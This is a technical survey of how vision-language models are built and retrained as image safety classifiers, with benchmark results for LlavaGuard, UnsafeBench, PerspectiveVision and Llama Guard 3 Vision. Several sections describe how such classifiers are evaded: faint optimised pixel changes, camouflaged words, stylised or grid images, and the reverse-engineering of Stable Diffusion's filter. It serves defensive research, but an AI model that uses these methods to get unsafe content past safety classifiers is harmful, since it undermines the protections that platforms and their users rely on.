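# Adversarial Retraining of Vision-Language Models Used as Image Safety Classifiers

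## How a vision-language model judges whether an image is safe

An image safety classifier is a model that decides whether an image violates a content policy, such as a rule against graphic violence. Online platforms run these classifiers on pictures that users upload, and developers of image generators run them on the generator's output before anyone sees it. Older classifiers sort images into fixed categories such as nudity or weapons. Since about 2024, many developers have built classifiers by further training a vision-language model (VLM) on labelled safe and unsafe images. A VLM takes images and text together and returns text or a score. Some developers then use adversarial retraining, in which they collect images that such a classifier gets wrong, label them correctly and train on those too.

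A VLM suits this job because it can take the policy as text alongside the image. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed-category classifier needs retraining whenever the rules change. The paper's benchmark applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share of images that count as unsafe ranges from none under the most permissive policy to 59 percent under the strictest. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that safety is a relation between an image and the policy in force, so an image has no correct label until someone supplies the policy.

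### From pixels to a score

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google classifier built on the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a general VLM. Suppose someone submits a photograph of a street fight to the classifier.

A VLM first passes the image to its image encoder, which turns pixels into numerical features. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the encoder accepts only images of 896 by 896 pixels, so the software resizes the photograph to fit. The encoder then cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each of the 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches until 256 vectors remain. Each one represents an area of 56 by 56 pixels.

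A connector, which is a single layer, then converts each image vector to the length the language model uses for words. In this version of Gemma 3, that length is 2,560 numbers (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). *PaliGemma* (2024), which covers an earlier Google model with a similar layout, explains that equal lengths allow image and word vectors to sit in one sequence. Other VLMs differ in their components, but *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same general plan of encoder, connector and language model.

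According to the Gemma 3 report, resizing images to a fixed input size can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, especially in large or elongated images. A developer can have the software split the image into several crops and encode each one, which takes more computation. Without this step, if a knife disappears during resizing, later stages cannot recover it.

After the image vectors comes the prompt. ShieldGemma 2's prompt casts the model as a policy expert, quotes one policy in full, asks whether the image violates it, and requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". The language model processes the whole sequence and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The classifier keeps only the values for "Yes" and "No" and combines them:

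$$\text{score}=\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

Here $LL$ is the logarithm of the token's probability, and $T$ and $\alpha$ are settings that the developer chooses. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Raising either setting moves the score closer to 0.5. With $\alpha=0.1$, for example, the same photograph scores 0.64.

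The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. A children's app might block everything above 0.3 and a news archive only what exceeds 0.9, so the app would block the street fight at 0.67 and the archive would allow it. Thresholds also don't carry over between classifiers. When *SafeVision* (2025) compared several older detectors, it used a cut-off of 0.5 for one that looks for nudity and 0.9 for one that looks for weapons.

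Some classifiers, such as LlavaGuard (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), write out a rating, a category and a reason instead of giving a score. The category and reason give a human reviewer more to check, but a rating of only "safe" or "unsafe" leaves the operator no threshold to adjust.

### Fine-tuning

A VLM can judge whether an image is safe without further training. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists ten harm categories in a prompt to Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, and asks for "Yes" or "No". But general models tend to apply a built-in standard of what is unsafe. When Helff and colleagues compared LlavaGuard with the model it was fine-tuned from, the original model identified what was in the images well enough, but changing the policy had little effect on its verdicts.

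Supervised fine-tuning addresses this with worked examples. Each example consists of an image $x$, a prompt $p$ containing the policy, and the correct answer $y$. The training program computes how probable the model currently makes that answer and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid x,p,y_{<t}),$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the answer. For a one-word answer there is one term. If the right answer is "Yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. So an image that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has very little left to teach it, while a confident mistake produces a large correction. This is the basic reason for going to the trouble of hunting for errors.

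Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models, avoids most of that cost. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix 2,560 wide with $r=8$, full fine-tuning would adjust about 6.55 million numbers, while LoRA would adjust 40,960. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards, the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$, so the finished model runs no slower than the original. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that a small safety dataset worked as well with LoRA as with full updates, although it aimed to make VLMs answer users safely, not to turn them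 into classifiers.

According to Ye and colleagues, developers commonly freeze the image encoder and update only the connector and the language model. This takes less compute than training the whole model, but it limits what retraining can fix. If the frozen encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a harmful picture and a harmless one, the language model has almost no information to tell them apart, however many examples it is trained on.

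### Why developers train on generated images

Real unsafe images are scarce, and some kinds are scarcer than others. Helff and colleagues started from an existing research collection in which most of the unsafe pictures showed violence or hate, with almost no sexual content and few images of self-harm or animal cruelty. They had to search the web until each category held at least 100 images. People also have to look at such material to collect it. Some of it, above all sexual images of children, is illegal to possess in most countries. Many countries also ban generated versions, so synthetic images (images made by a generative model) can't fill that gap.

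Elsewhere, synthetic images help, mainly because the developer decides what is in them. *SingGuard* (2026), on a classifier from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes using synthetic examples to fill rare categories that public datasets barely cover. Piao and colleagues used an image editor to change only the offending part of an unsafe picture, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. A model can't tell the two pictures apart by the overall look of the scene. But a classifier trained mostly on one generator's pictures may learn that generator's style along with the harm, so results on synthetic test images may not hold for photographs.

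### Four kinds of difficult input

A borderline image is an unaltered picture close to a policy's boundary between safe and unsafe. Both classifiers and people may misjudge it in either direction. Helff and colleagues had annotators rate borderline cases "barely safe" or "moderately unsafe". Human reviewers were 89 percent accurate on the benchmark by Song and colleagues, which concentrates on images near policy boundaries. When a classifier disagrees with the label on such an image, the label is sometimes wrong.

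Even when a picture's meaning is clear, an attacker can use the model's internals to compute a faint pattern of pixel changes that pushes the verdict towards "safe". Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* on Meta's classifier for conversations that include images. With no colour value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier labelled safe rose from 21 to 70 percent. They had full access to the weights and tested only 100 conversations, and their classifier judges an image together with a user's question, so the figure is best taken as a bad case for one system.

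Ordinary transformations include blur, compression, fog and changes in contrast. A picture picks up several of them when people save and repost it many times. Someone who wants to get an image past a filter can also apply them on purpose.

An image can also hide a harmful message in a scene, with objects or shading arranged to form a word that people can read but the model misses. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that people found the word in about 96 percent of images of the type hardest for models, while the best of twelve VLMs found it in about 2 percent. The human figure comes from four participants who knew there was something to find. Among 114 others who did not know, 71 percent of those on phones and 64 percent of those on desktop computers recognised such posts as harmful, which is probably closer to how often people notice them while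 scrolling.

Researchers use "adversarial" for all four. The ShieldGemma 2 paper, for instance, applies it to borderline images that nobody has tampered with. It is more precise to use "evading example" only for an unsafe image that a classifier wrongly passes because of how someone made or altered it.

The loose usage matters because training on one kind need not help with another. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), image classifiers trained against optimised pixel changes handled blur well but got worse on severe fog and contrast changes. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found the same weakness on fog and contrast, but noted that two earlier studies had reported overall gains. More recently, *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reported that VLMs resisted ordinary corruptions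 better when their encoders had gone through adversarial training on web-scale data. Some transfer evidently occurs, but nobody can assume it without a test. Training on faint pixel noise seems even less likely to teach a model to read a word formed by seashells.

### The retraining loop

To begin adversarial retraining, the developer runs the classifier, or a stand-in such as an older version of it, on a large pool of images and keeps those where its verdict looks wrong. The pool may include images reported by users, newly generated images, or images deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

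The next step is to confirm the labels, because an image that looks misclassified may not be. This can be the least reliable step, since people also disagree about many of the images a classifier misjudges. SingGuard used several large models to label each uncertain example and kept it only if the models agreed. The resulting labels matched human labels on the basic safe-or-unsafe question a little more than 90 percent of the time, so the classifier could still learn from a fair number of wrong labels. The agreement rule also tends to discard the most ambiguous examples, some of which are the ones the classifier most needs.

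The developer then mixes the confirmed errors with ordinary data. A batch of only unsafe images that had slipped through would reward the model for answering "Yes" to everything, so the batch also needs harmless lookalikes. Narrow training also harms performance on other tasks. Piao and colleagues found that VLMs fine-tuned under a single fixed policy did badly on policies not used in their training, and often lost some of their basic ability to follow instructions.

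Retraining uses the same supervised fine-tuning as before, with or without LoRA, but it can fail. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained an ordinary VLM directly on images with optimised pixel changes, and its performance fell on both clean and attacked images. The same training helped when they first replaced the encoder with one that already resisted attacks. They tested captioning and answering questions about pictures, so safety classifiers could fail the same way, but the study doesn't show whether they do.

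Finally, the developer tests the retrained classifier on new images, since testing it on the training images would only show that it had memorised its corrections. Accuracy can still be misleadingly high if the new images are similar to those used in training. The larger classifier of Song and colleagues reached 86 percent accuracy on new images under the kinds of policy it had trained on, and 70 percent under policies held back from training. The equivalent for attacks is a held-out attack type, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. An adaptive attack, which somebody designs specifically against the retrained classifier, is a harder test. Any attacks that succeed can be used to start the next round of retraining.

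### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier gives these verdicts on 100 unsafe and 100 safe images:

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe images | 80 | 20 |
| 100 safe images | 10 | 90 |

Recall is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, here 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, here 89 percent (80 out of 90). F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Here it is 84 percent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless images that the classifier flags, here 10 percent.

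Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack images that a classifier passes as safe. Suppose a classifier passes 20 of 100 unsafe images. After an attacker alters all 100, it passes those 20 and 32 others, so the ASR is 52 percent. Some studies would exclude the original 20 and report 32 of 80, or 40 percent.

Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe images are. On a platform where 1 image in 100 is unsafe, out of every 10,000 images the same classifier would flag 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 89 percent to about 7 percent.

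F1 can also mislead. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 67 percent on a balanced test, and one general VLM in the comparison by Song and colleagues had an F1 of 66 percent with an accuracy of 50 percent, no better than chance. Chi and colleagues' results show why it helps to compare several metrics. On prompts with images, GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, caught 84 percent of the harmful ones against 62 percent for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but it also flagged 49 percent of the harmless ones against 5 percent. (Chi and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals to answer as "unsafe" verdicts, which may account for part of that.) Lowering the threshold until the classifier flags every image brings the ASR down to zero, so a fall in ASR after retraining means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

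## The first vision-language safety classifiers, 2022 to 2024

The first image safety classifiers to combine vision and language did not read a policy. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on about 400 million captioned images, so that a picture and a fitting description receive similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$:

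$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A developer can store the vector for a word such as "nudity" and flag every image whose vector has a cosine similarity with it above a threshold. This takes little compute and little or no training, but the developer has to express the whole rule in a handful of stored vectors.

### Filters built on CLIP

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced a classifier called Q16. The name comes from a questionnaire for documenting datasets, in which question 16 asks whether any of the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. Q16 stores two text vectors, which start as encodings of sentences that describe an image as positive or negative. Training adjusts only these vectors, not CLIP, to separate a set of labelled images as well as possible. Q16 then gives a new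 image the label of whichever vector is closer.

The labels came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), for which 2,716 people had rated 2,941 images on moral and related scales. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 images with the lowest moral ratings as inappropriate and the 712 with the highest as counterexamples. With the best image encoder, Q16 matched 96 percent of these labels. Conventional networks pre-trained on the ImageNet photograph collections matched 78 to 85 percent. The test included only clear cases, leaving out the 1,267 images with middling ratings.

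Schramowski and colleagues intended Q16 to help people check datasets. They deliberately had it flag too many images, so that a person could review them, and it flagged about 40,000 of the roughly 1.2 million in the standard version of ImageNet. They also warned that what Q16 classifies as "inappropriate" reflects the views of the people who made and rated the SMID images.

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with a filter that works in a similar way. A note on the model's page, Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, explains that the filter checks generated images against hard-coded concepts, which the developers chose to hide. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what the concepts were. The filter compares each image with 17 stored vectors, one for each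 concept, and blacks out the image if its similarity to any vector exceeds that vector's threshold. Three more vectors represent depictions of children, and a close match with one of those lowers the other thresholds. All 17 concepts are sexual, so the filter does not cover violence or gore.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues generated 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of them. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to sexual concepts. Schramowski and colleagues avoided the filter in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) because of its high false positive rate, though they considered it suitable for warning users.

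Filters like these have no good way to encode an exception. A policy might forbid nudity but allow anatomical drawings, and no single vector obviously represents that rule.

### LlavaGuard and the changing label

LlavaGuard, from some of the same researchers in Darmstadt, reads its safety policy from the prompt. Helff and colleagues presented the first version at a workshop in 2024. The default policy has nine categories, each with one list of what an image should not show and another of what it can. The nudity rule, for instance, prohibits visible genitalia but allows sex education. An operator can change the policy by moving an item from one list to the other.

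For this version they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, on 2,952 images, mostly from SMID. Only 537 were unsafe, so they repeated unsafe images until the two classes were balanced. Training with LoRA took less than an hour on four processors. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model caught 15 percent of the unsafe test images. Afterwards it caught 92 percent, but its FPR rose from 2 to 20 percent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on unsafe and on safe images, rose from 56 to 86 percent. Some of that gain may have come from flagging more images overall rather than from better recognition of harmful content. A 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model with no safety training reached a balanced accuracy of 82 percent.

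Helff and colleagues published a later version, trained directly on policy changes, at the ICML conference in 2025. Human annotators gave every image a category and one of four ratings, from "highly unsafe" to "generally safe". The classifier only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The finer ratings let the researchers check whether it does worse on images near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and they found only a small difference.

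Helff and colleagues add examples they call policy exceptions. If an annotator has marked a photograph of a stabbing as unsafe under the violence rule, they add a copy of the example in which the prompt permits violence and the correct answer is "safe". In the notation of the loss function given earlier, the image $x$ stays the same while the prompt $p$ and the answer $y$ change, so the model can get both examples right only by using the prompt.

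In another kind of copy, the prompt permits up to three categories unrelated to the image, such as nudity and animal cruelty, and the answer stays "unsafe". Without these copies, the model could learn that any permission in the prompt means the image is safe.

Each answer also includes a written reason. Writing thousands of these by hand would take too long, and a VLM given only the image and the policy often wrote reasons that ignored the policy. Helff and colleagues therefore gave the VLM the correct rating and category, along with any exception, and had it write a matching reason. This method produces consistent training text, but humans supervised only the ratings and categories, and a reason written to fit a known answer may not describe how the classifier reaches its answer.

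The finished dataset has 5,466 examples, of which 824 serve as a test set. The results on that set, in percent, were as follows:

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Policy exception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, before fine-tuning | 29 | 75 | 61 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 81 | 73 | 77 |
| ImageGuard | 83 | 61 | 71 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 67 |
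| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 87 | 88 | 89 | 87 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 91 | 88 | 91 | 90 |

The policy exception score (PES) combines balanced accuracy with the policy exception rate (PER), which is the share of policy exceptions that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{PES}=\frac{2\times\text{PER}\times\text{Acc}}{\text{PER}+\text{Acc}}$$

This score is misleading at the low end. The correct answer to every policy exception is "safe", so a classifier that passes everything has a PER of 100 percent and a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. That gives a PES of 67, which is what Llama Guard 3 Vision got. LlavaGuard 7B got about 89 percent of the exceptions right and ImageGuard about 17 percent, calculated from the scores in the table. ImageGuard is also a fine-tuned VLM, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't teach a model to follow a changed policy unless the training examples require it.

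These exceptions only switch off whole categories, which is much easier than applying a rule the model wasn't trained on. Piao and colleagues criticised LlavaGuard in 2026 for using the same taxonomy in training and evaluation.

Helff and colleagues also ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, where it rated about 20,000 images unsafe, half as many as Q16 flagged. They attributed the difference mainly to Q16's inability to tell ordinary pictures of weapons from objectionable ones. People agreed with 88 percent of LlavaGuard's ratings on a mix of real and generated images from several sources, but they were reviewing ratings LlavaGuard had already given, which tends to raise agreement.

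### UnsafeBench

Helff and colleagues trained LlavaGuard on SMID and web images and named synthetic images as the main thing to add. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers handle real and generated images equally well.

UnsafeBench uses 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The researchers derived 158 search phrases from these categories and used them to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. The searches produced 12,932 images. Two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. After they dropped images that nobody could classify, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were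 unsafe.

The annotators often disagreed. Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, a statistic defined as

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that chance would produce. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these annotators got a little less than halfway from one to the other. Many of a classifier's "errors" on this benchmark are therefore debatable, and Google later relabelled the images for its work on ShieldGemma 2.

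Qu and colleagues compared eight classifiers. Four used CLIP features: Q16, the Stable Diffusion filter, a general detector called MultiHeaded and a detector of sexual images called NSFW_Detector. NudeNet, which also detects sexual images, was a smaller network trained from scratch. The other three, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V, were general VLMs without safety fine-tuning.

Only the VLMs covered all 11 categories. GPT-4V had an overall F1 of 0.71, InstructBLIP 0.56 and LLaVA 0.55. Because 40 percent of the images were unsafe, a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 0.57, so by this measure the two unmodified open models did slightly worse than that. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when asked only whether an image was safe, and about 0.7 when the prompt included definitions. It cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images, which was too expensive and slow for a large platform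 or dataset.

Hateful images were especially hard to classify. GPT-4V missed 14 percent of them and flagged 43 percent of the harmless images in that category, while Q16 missed 31 percent of the hateful images and flagged 17 percent of the harmless ones. Both models missed the same 58 images, some of which showed neo-Nazi tattoos and antisemitic caricatures.

The gap between real and generated images depended largely on the classifier's training data. For sexual content, the Stable Diffusion filter's F1 fell from 0.83 on real images to 0.73 on generated ones. NSFW_Detector, which was trained on real images, fell from 0.78 to 0.68. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, rose from 0.69 to 0.82. GPT-4V's overall score barely changed. LLaVA and InstructBLIP did better on generated images, but a larger share of those images, which came from Lexica, was unsafe (44 percent, compared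 with 36 percent of the real images), and that alone raises F1.

Qu and colleagues noticed that classifiers often missed generated images in a painterly style or arranged as a grid of smaller pictures. To test this, they altered real photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. After they removed versions whose content had changed, only 17 photographs and 153 variants remained, which is enough to show that the effect exists but not to estimate its size.

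### The robustness test

For each classifier except GPT-4V, whose internals are not public, Qu and colleagues took random samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly. They added either random noise or one of three kinds of optimised pixel change. FGSM computes the change in a single step, while PGD and DeepFool take many steps. No colour value changed by more than about 2.5 on the 255-point scale. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of the classifiers on real images, which is the percentage of images they still classified correctly.

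| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 100 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Q16 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 17 |
| InstructBLIP | 100 | 62 | 47 | 16 |
| LLaVA | 95 | 78 | 71 | 46 |

Random noise had almost no effect, but optimised changes of the same size defeated the older classifiers almost completely. Most classifiers did somewhat worse still on generated images. The VLMs held up better, and Qu and colleagues suggest that classifiers built on large pre-trained models are more robust than small ones trained from scratch.

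That advantage may be smaller than it appears. The paper's headline figure for LLaVA on real images, 73 percent, is an average over all four columns, including the random noise. An attacker would choose the method that works best, which leaves LLaVA at 46 percent and InstructBLIP at 16. The attacks on the VLMs also differed from the others, because a VLM answers in free text and the attack has to steer it towards a particular answer. PGD fooled every older classifier nearly every time but did worse than DeepFool against both VLMs, possibly because it suited them poorly. The measure also counts safe images that an attack caused a classifier to flag as unsafe, so it does not equal 100 percent minus the ASR.

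### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues then built their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model with LoRA on 80 percent of the UnsafeBench images. Each training example contained an image, a prompt that listed unsafe categories, and the correct answer, which named the violated category if there was one. They varied the examples in three ways.

Category shuffling removes a random number of irrelevant categories from the prompt and puts the rest in random order. This stops the model from memorising a fixed list or learning, for example, that the third item is usually the answer.

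Label flipping works much like LlavaGuard's policy exceptions, except that PerspectiveVision's prompt leaves out the violated category instead of explicitly permitting it. For every unsafe image, Qu and colleagues made a second example whose prompt listed only categories the image did not violate, with "safe" as the correct answer. For example, a violent picture is labeled safe when the prompt lists only spam and nudity.

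Flipping worsens the imbalance between classes. The original data had about three safe images for every two unsafe ones. Adding a flipped copy of each unsafe image changes the ratio to five "safe" answers for every two "unsafe", and a model can lower its loss by answering "safe" more often. Qu and colleagues therefore added examples to the smaller class until the two were equal.

On the remaining 20 percent of UnsafeBench, PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 0.84 against 0.72 for GPT-4V. A set of small classifiers on top of CLIP features, one for each category, did slightly better at 0.86. The case for fine-tuning a VLM thus rests on images from elsewhere. Across five outside datasets, the plain average of the published F1 scores is 0.81 for PerspectiveVision, 0.79 for GPT-4V and 0.70 for the CLIP classifiers. (The paper gives somewhat higher averages for all three, with the same ranking.)

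But three of those five datasets, covering pornography, self-harm and violent behaviour, appear from their descriptions to contain only unsafe images. Such datasets can't test for false alarms, and a classifier that flags every image would get a perfect F1. PerspectiveVision scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on these three, but 0.56 on SMID and 0.68 on a set of 800 generated images. It still beat GPT-4V on the last two, but its scores there are a better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar material. The SMID score is probably low partly because SMID's moral ratings don't match the 11 categories closely.

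PerspectiveVision also did far better than the original LLaVA in the robustness test. Even under the most effective attack, it correctly classified 93 percent of images from the UnsafeBench test set and 88 percent of those from the generated set. This is surprising because the training data contained no attacked images. Qu and colleagues credit the variety of generated images in training, but they report no comparison with a model trained without them. They also tested the fine-tuned and original models on different samples of images. Fine-tuning may also have made the model more confident, so that reversing its classification would require a larger pixel change. A test with a higher limit on pixel changes could have checked this, but they kept the same small limit.

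### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision in November 2024 to check conversations with chatbots that accept images. It can classify either the user's text and image (prompt classification) or the chatbot's reply to them (response classification).

Chi and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision on 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification. People wrote prompts to go with images, and Meta's models generated the replies. To get enough harmful replies, the researchers used jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals. People or Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger language model, labeled the examples. As in PerspectiveVision, the researchers dropped categories that an example did not violate and shuffled the numbers of the remaining categories. They do not mention flipping any labels,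 so this augmentation did not directly train the model to pass content whose category was missing from the policy.

Response classification worked much better than prompt classification, with F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.73. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous prompts. If someone sends a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this", the risk depends on which object they mean, and a reply usually makes that clear.

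They also state that the model is not meant to be an image safety classifier. This helps explain its 0.6 percent recall in the LlavaGuard comparison, where it judged images without a conversation. The result shows that the model is unsuited to that task, but it is little evidence of how well the model does the task it was built for.

In their robustness test, the rise in missed harmful cases from 21 to 70 percent, described earlier, applies only to prompt classification with pixel changes limited to 8 steps. Without a limit, misses reached 82 percent. Altering the user's image had much less effect on response classification, where misses rose from 6 to 22 percent under the same limit and to 27 percent without one.

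Chi and colleagues think response classification resists these attacks because the verdict depends mostly on the text of the reply, which altering the image does not change. Their tests on text-only conversations support this. When they attacked the reply itself, the miss rate rose from 16 to 75 percent, although a real attacker would struggle to control what the chatbot writes. A classifier that judges images alone has no reply to assess, so the prompt figures are the more relevant warning for image safety.

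They advise developers to run both modes together and to use adversarial training for further robustness. For safety-critical applications, they suggest restricting image input or adding a text-only safeguard. They do not expect these measures to make the system secure, and note that researchers currently consider complete robustness impossible.

### Robustness and successors after 2024

By the end of 2024, fine-tuning had clearly improved accuracy but had not ensured robustness. LlavaGuard and PerspectiveVision caught far more unsafe images than the models they started from, and both could apply a policy with some categories switched off. PerspectiveVision withstood changes of about 2.5 steps, while Llama Guard 3 Vision missed most harmful prompts at 8 steps. The models and tasks differ too much to say whether PerspectiveVision would also have failed at 8 steps.

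The underlying models remained vulnerable to optimised pixel changes. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, found that such changes made both LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision less accurate on ordinary questions about pictures. Llama lost less accuracy, though it started from a lower level. Other researchers were by then training image encoders to resist these changes.

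Two of these classifiers have direct successors. One is QwenGuard, which the Darmstadt group offers through AIML-TUDA, its account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. QwenGuard replaces LLaVA with the newer Qwen2.5-VL but is trained on the same LlavaGuard dataset, so any weakness that comes from the data is likely to remain. PerspectiveVision doesn't seem to have a successor, but its dataset has stayed in use longer than the classifier itself.

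Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, replaced Llama Guard 3 Vision on 29 April 2025, according to Hugging Face (2025). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a drop-in replacement. The main restriction carried over, so Llama Guard 4 is also not designed to classify images without text. It does not support AI-generated images either, so it is not suitable for checking the output of an image generator.

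## Training image encoders against worst-case noise, 2022 to 2026

Changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels made Llama Guard 3 Vision miss most harmful prompts. The usual defence is adversarial training, which predates VLMs. The training program produces the model's errors itself instead of collecting them in rounds. At every step, it computes the small pixel change that most increases the current model's error, then trains the model on the changed image with the original label. Since 2022, researchers have applied this method to CLIP's image encoder, which LLaVA and many other VLMs use. A robust encoder could in principle protect every model built on it, including safety classifiers.

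### The min-max objective

For a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the pixels of image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training images and their labels $y$. The inner step looks for the change that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

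The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. A value of 128, for example, can become anything from 120 to 136. The budget applies to each value separately, so every pixel can change by the full amount at once.

No formula gives the worst-case change to an image directly, so most researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step method used in the UnsafeBench robustness test. After each step, PGD cuts the change back to the allowed size. Each step runs the model forwards and backwards, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary training update, so an update with ten inner steps takes roughly eleven times as much compute as usual. Using fewer steps saves compute but may miss the most harmful changes, in which case the model learns to resist only weak ones.

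### TeCoA

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, built their training method, TeCoA, on this comparison. If $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the text for class $k$, the loss on a changed image $z=x+\delta$ is

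$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau}},$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ a constant carried over from CLIP. Training changes only the image encoder. Conventional adversarial training uses numbered labels and ignores the text encoder, which, according to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), destroys the match between image and text vectors. CLIP needs that match to recognise classes outside the training set.

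Mao and colleagues reported that accuracy on attacked images rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The noise was very faint. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) gives the original settings as a noise budget of 1/255 and only two inner steps.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identified two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains only against ImageNet class names, so the features for anything else can become badly distorted. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which depends only on a vector's direction, so training can change the vector's length arbitrarily. CLIP's own classification ignores length, but a VLM's connector receives the unnormalized vector, so a large change in length can spoil the VLM's answers.

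### FARE and the replaceable encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed an alternative called FARE, which needs no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and trains the new one with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

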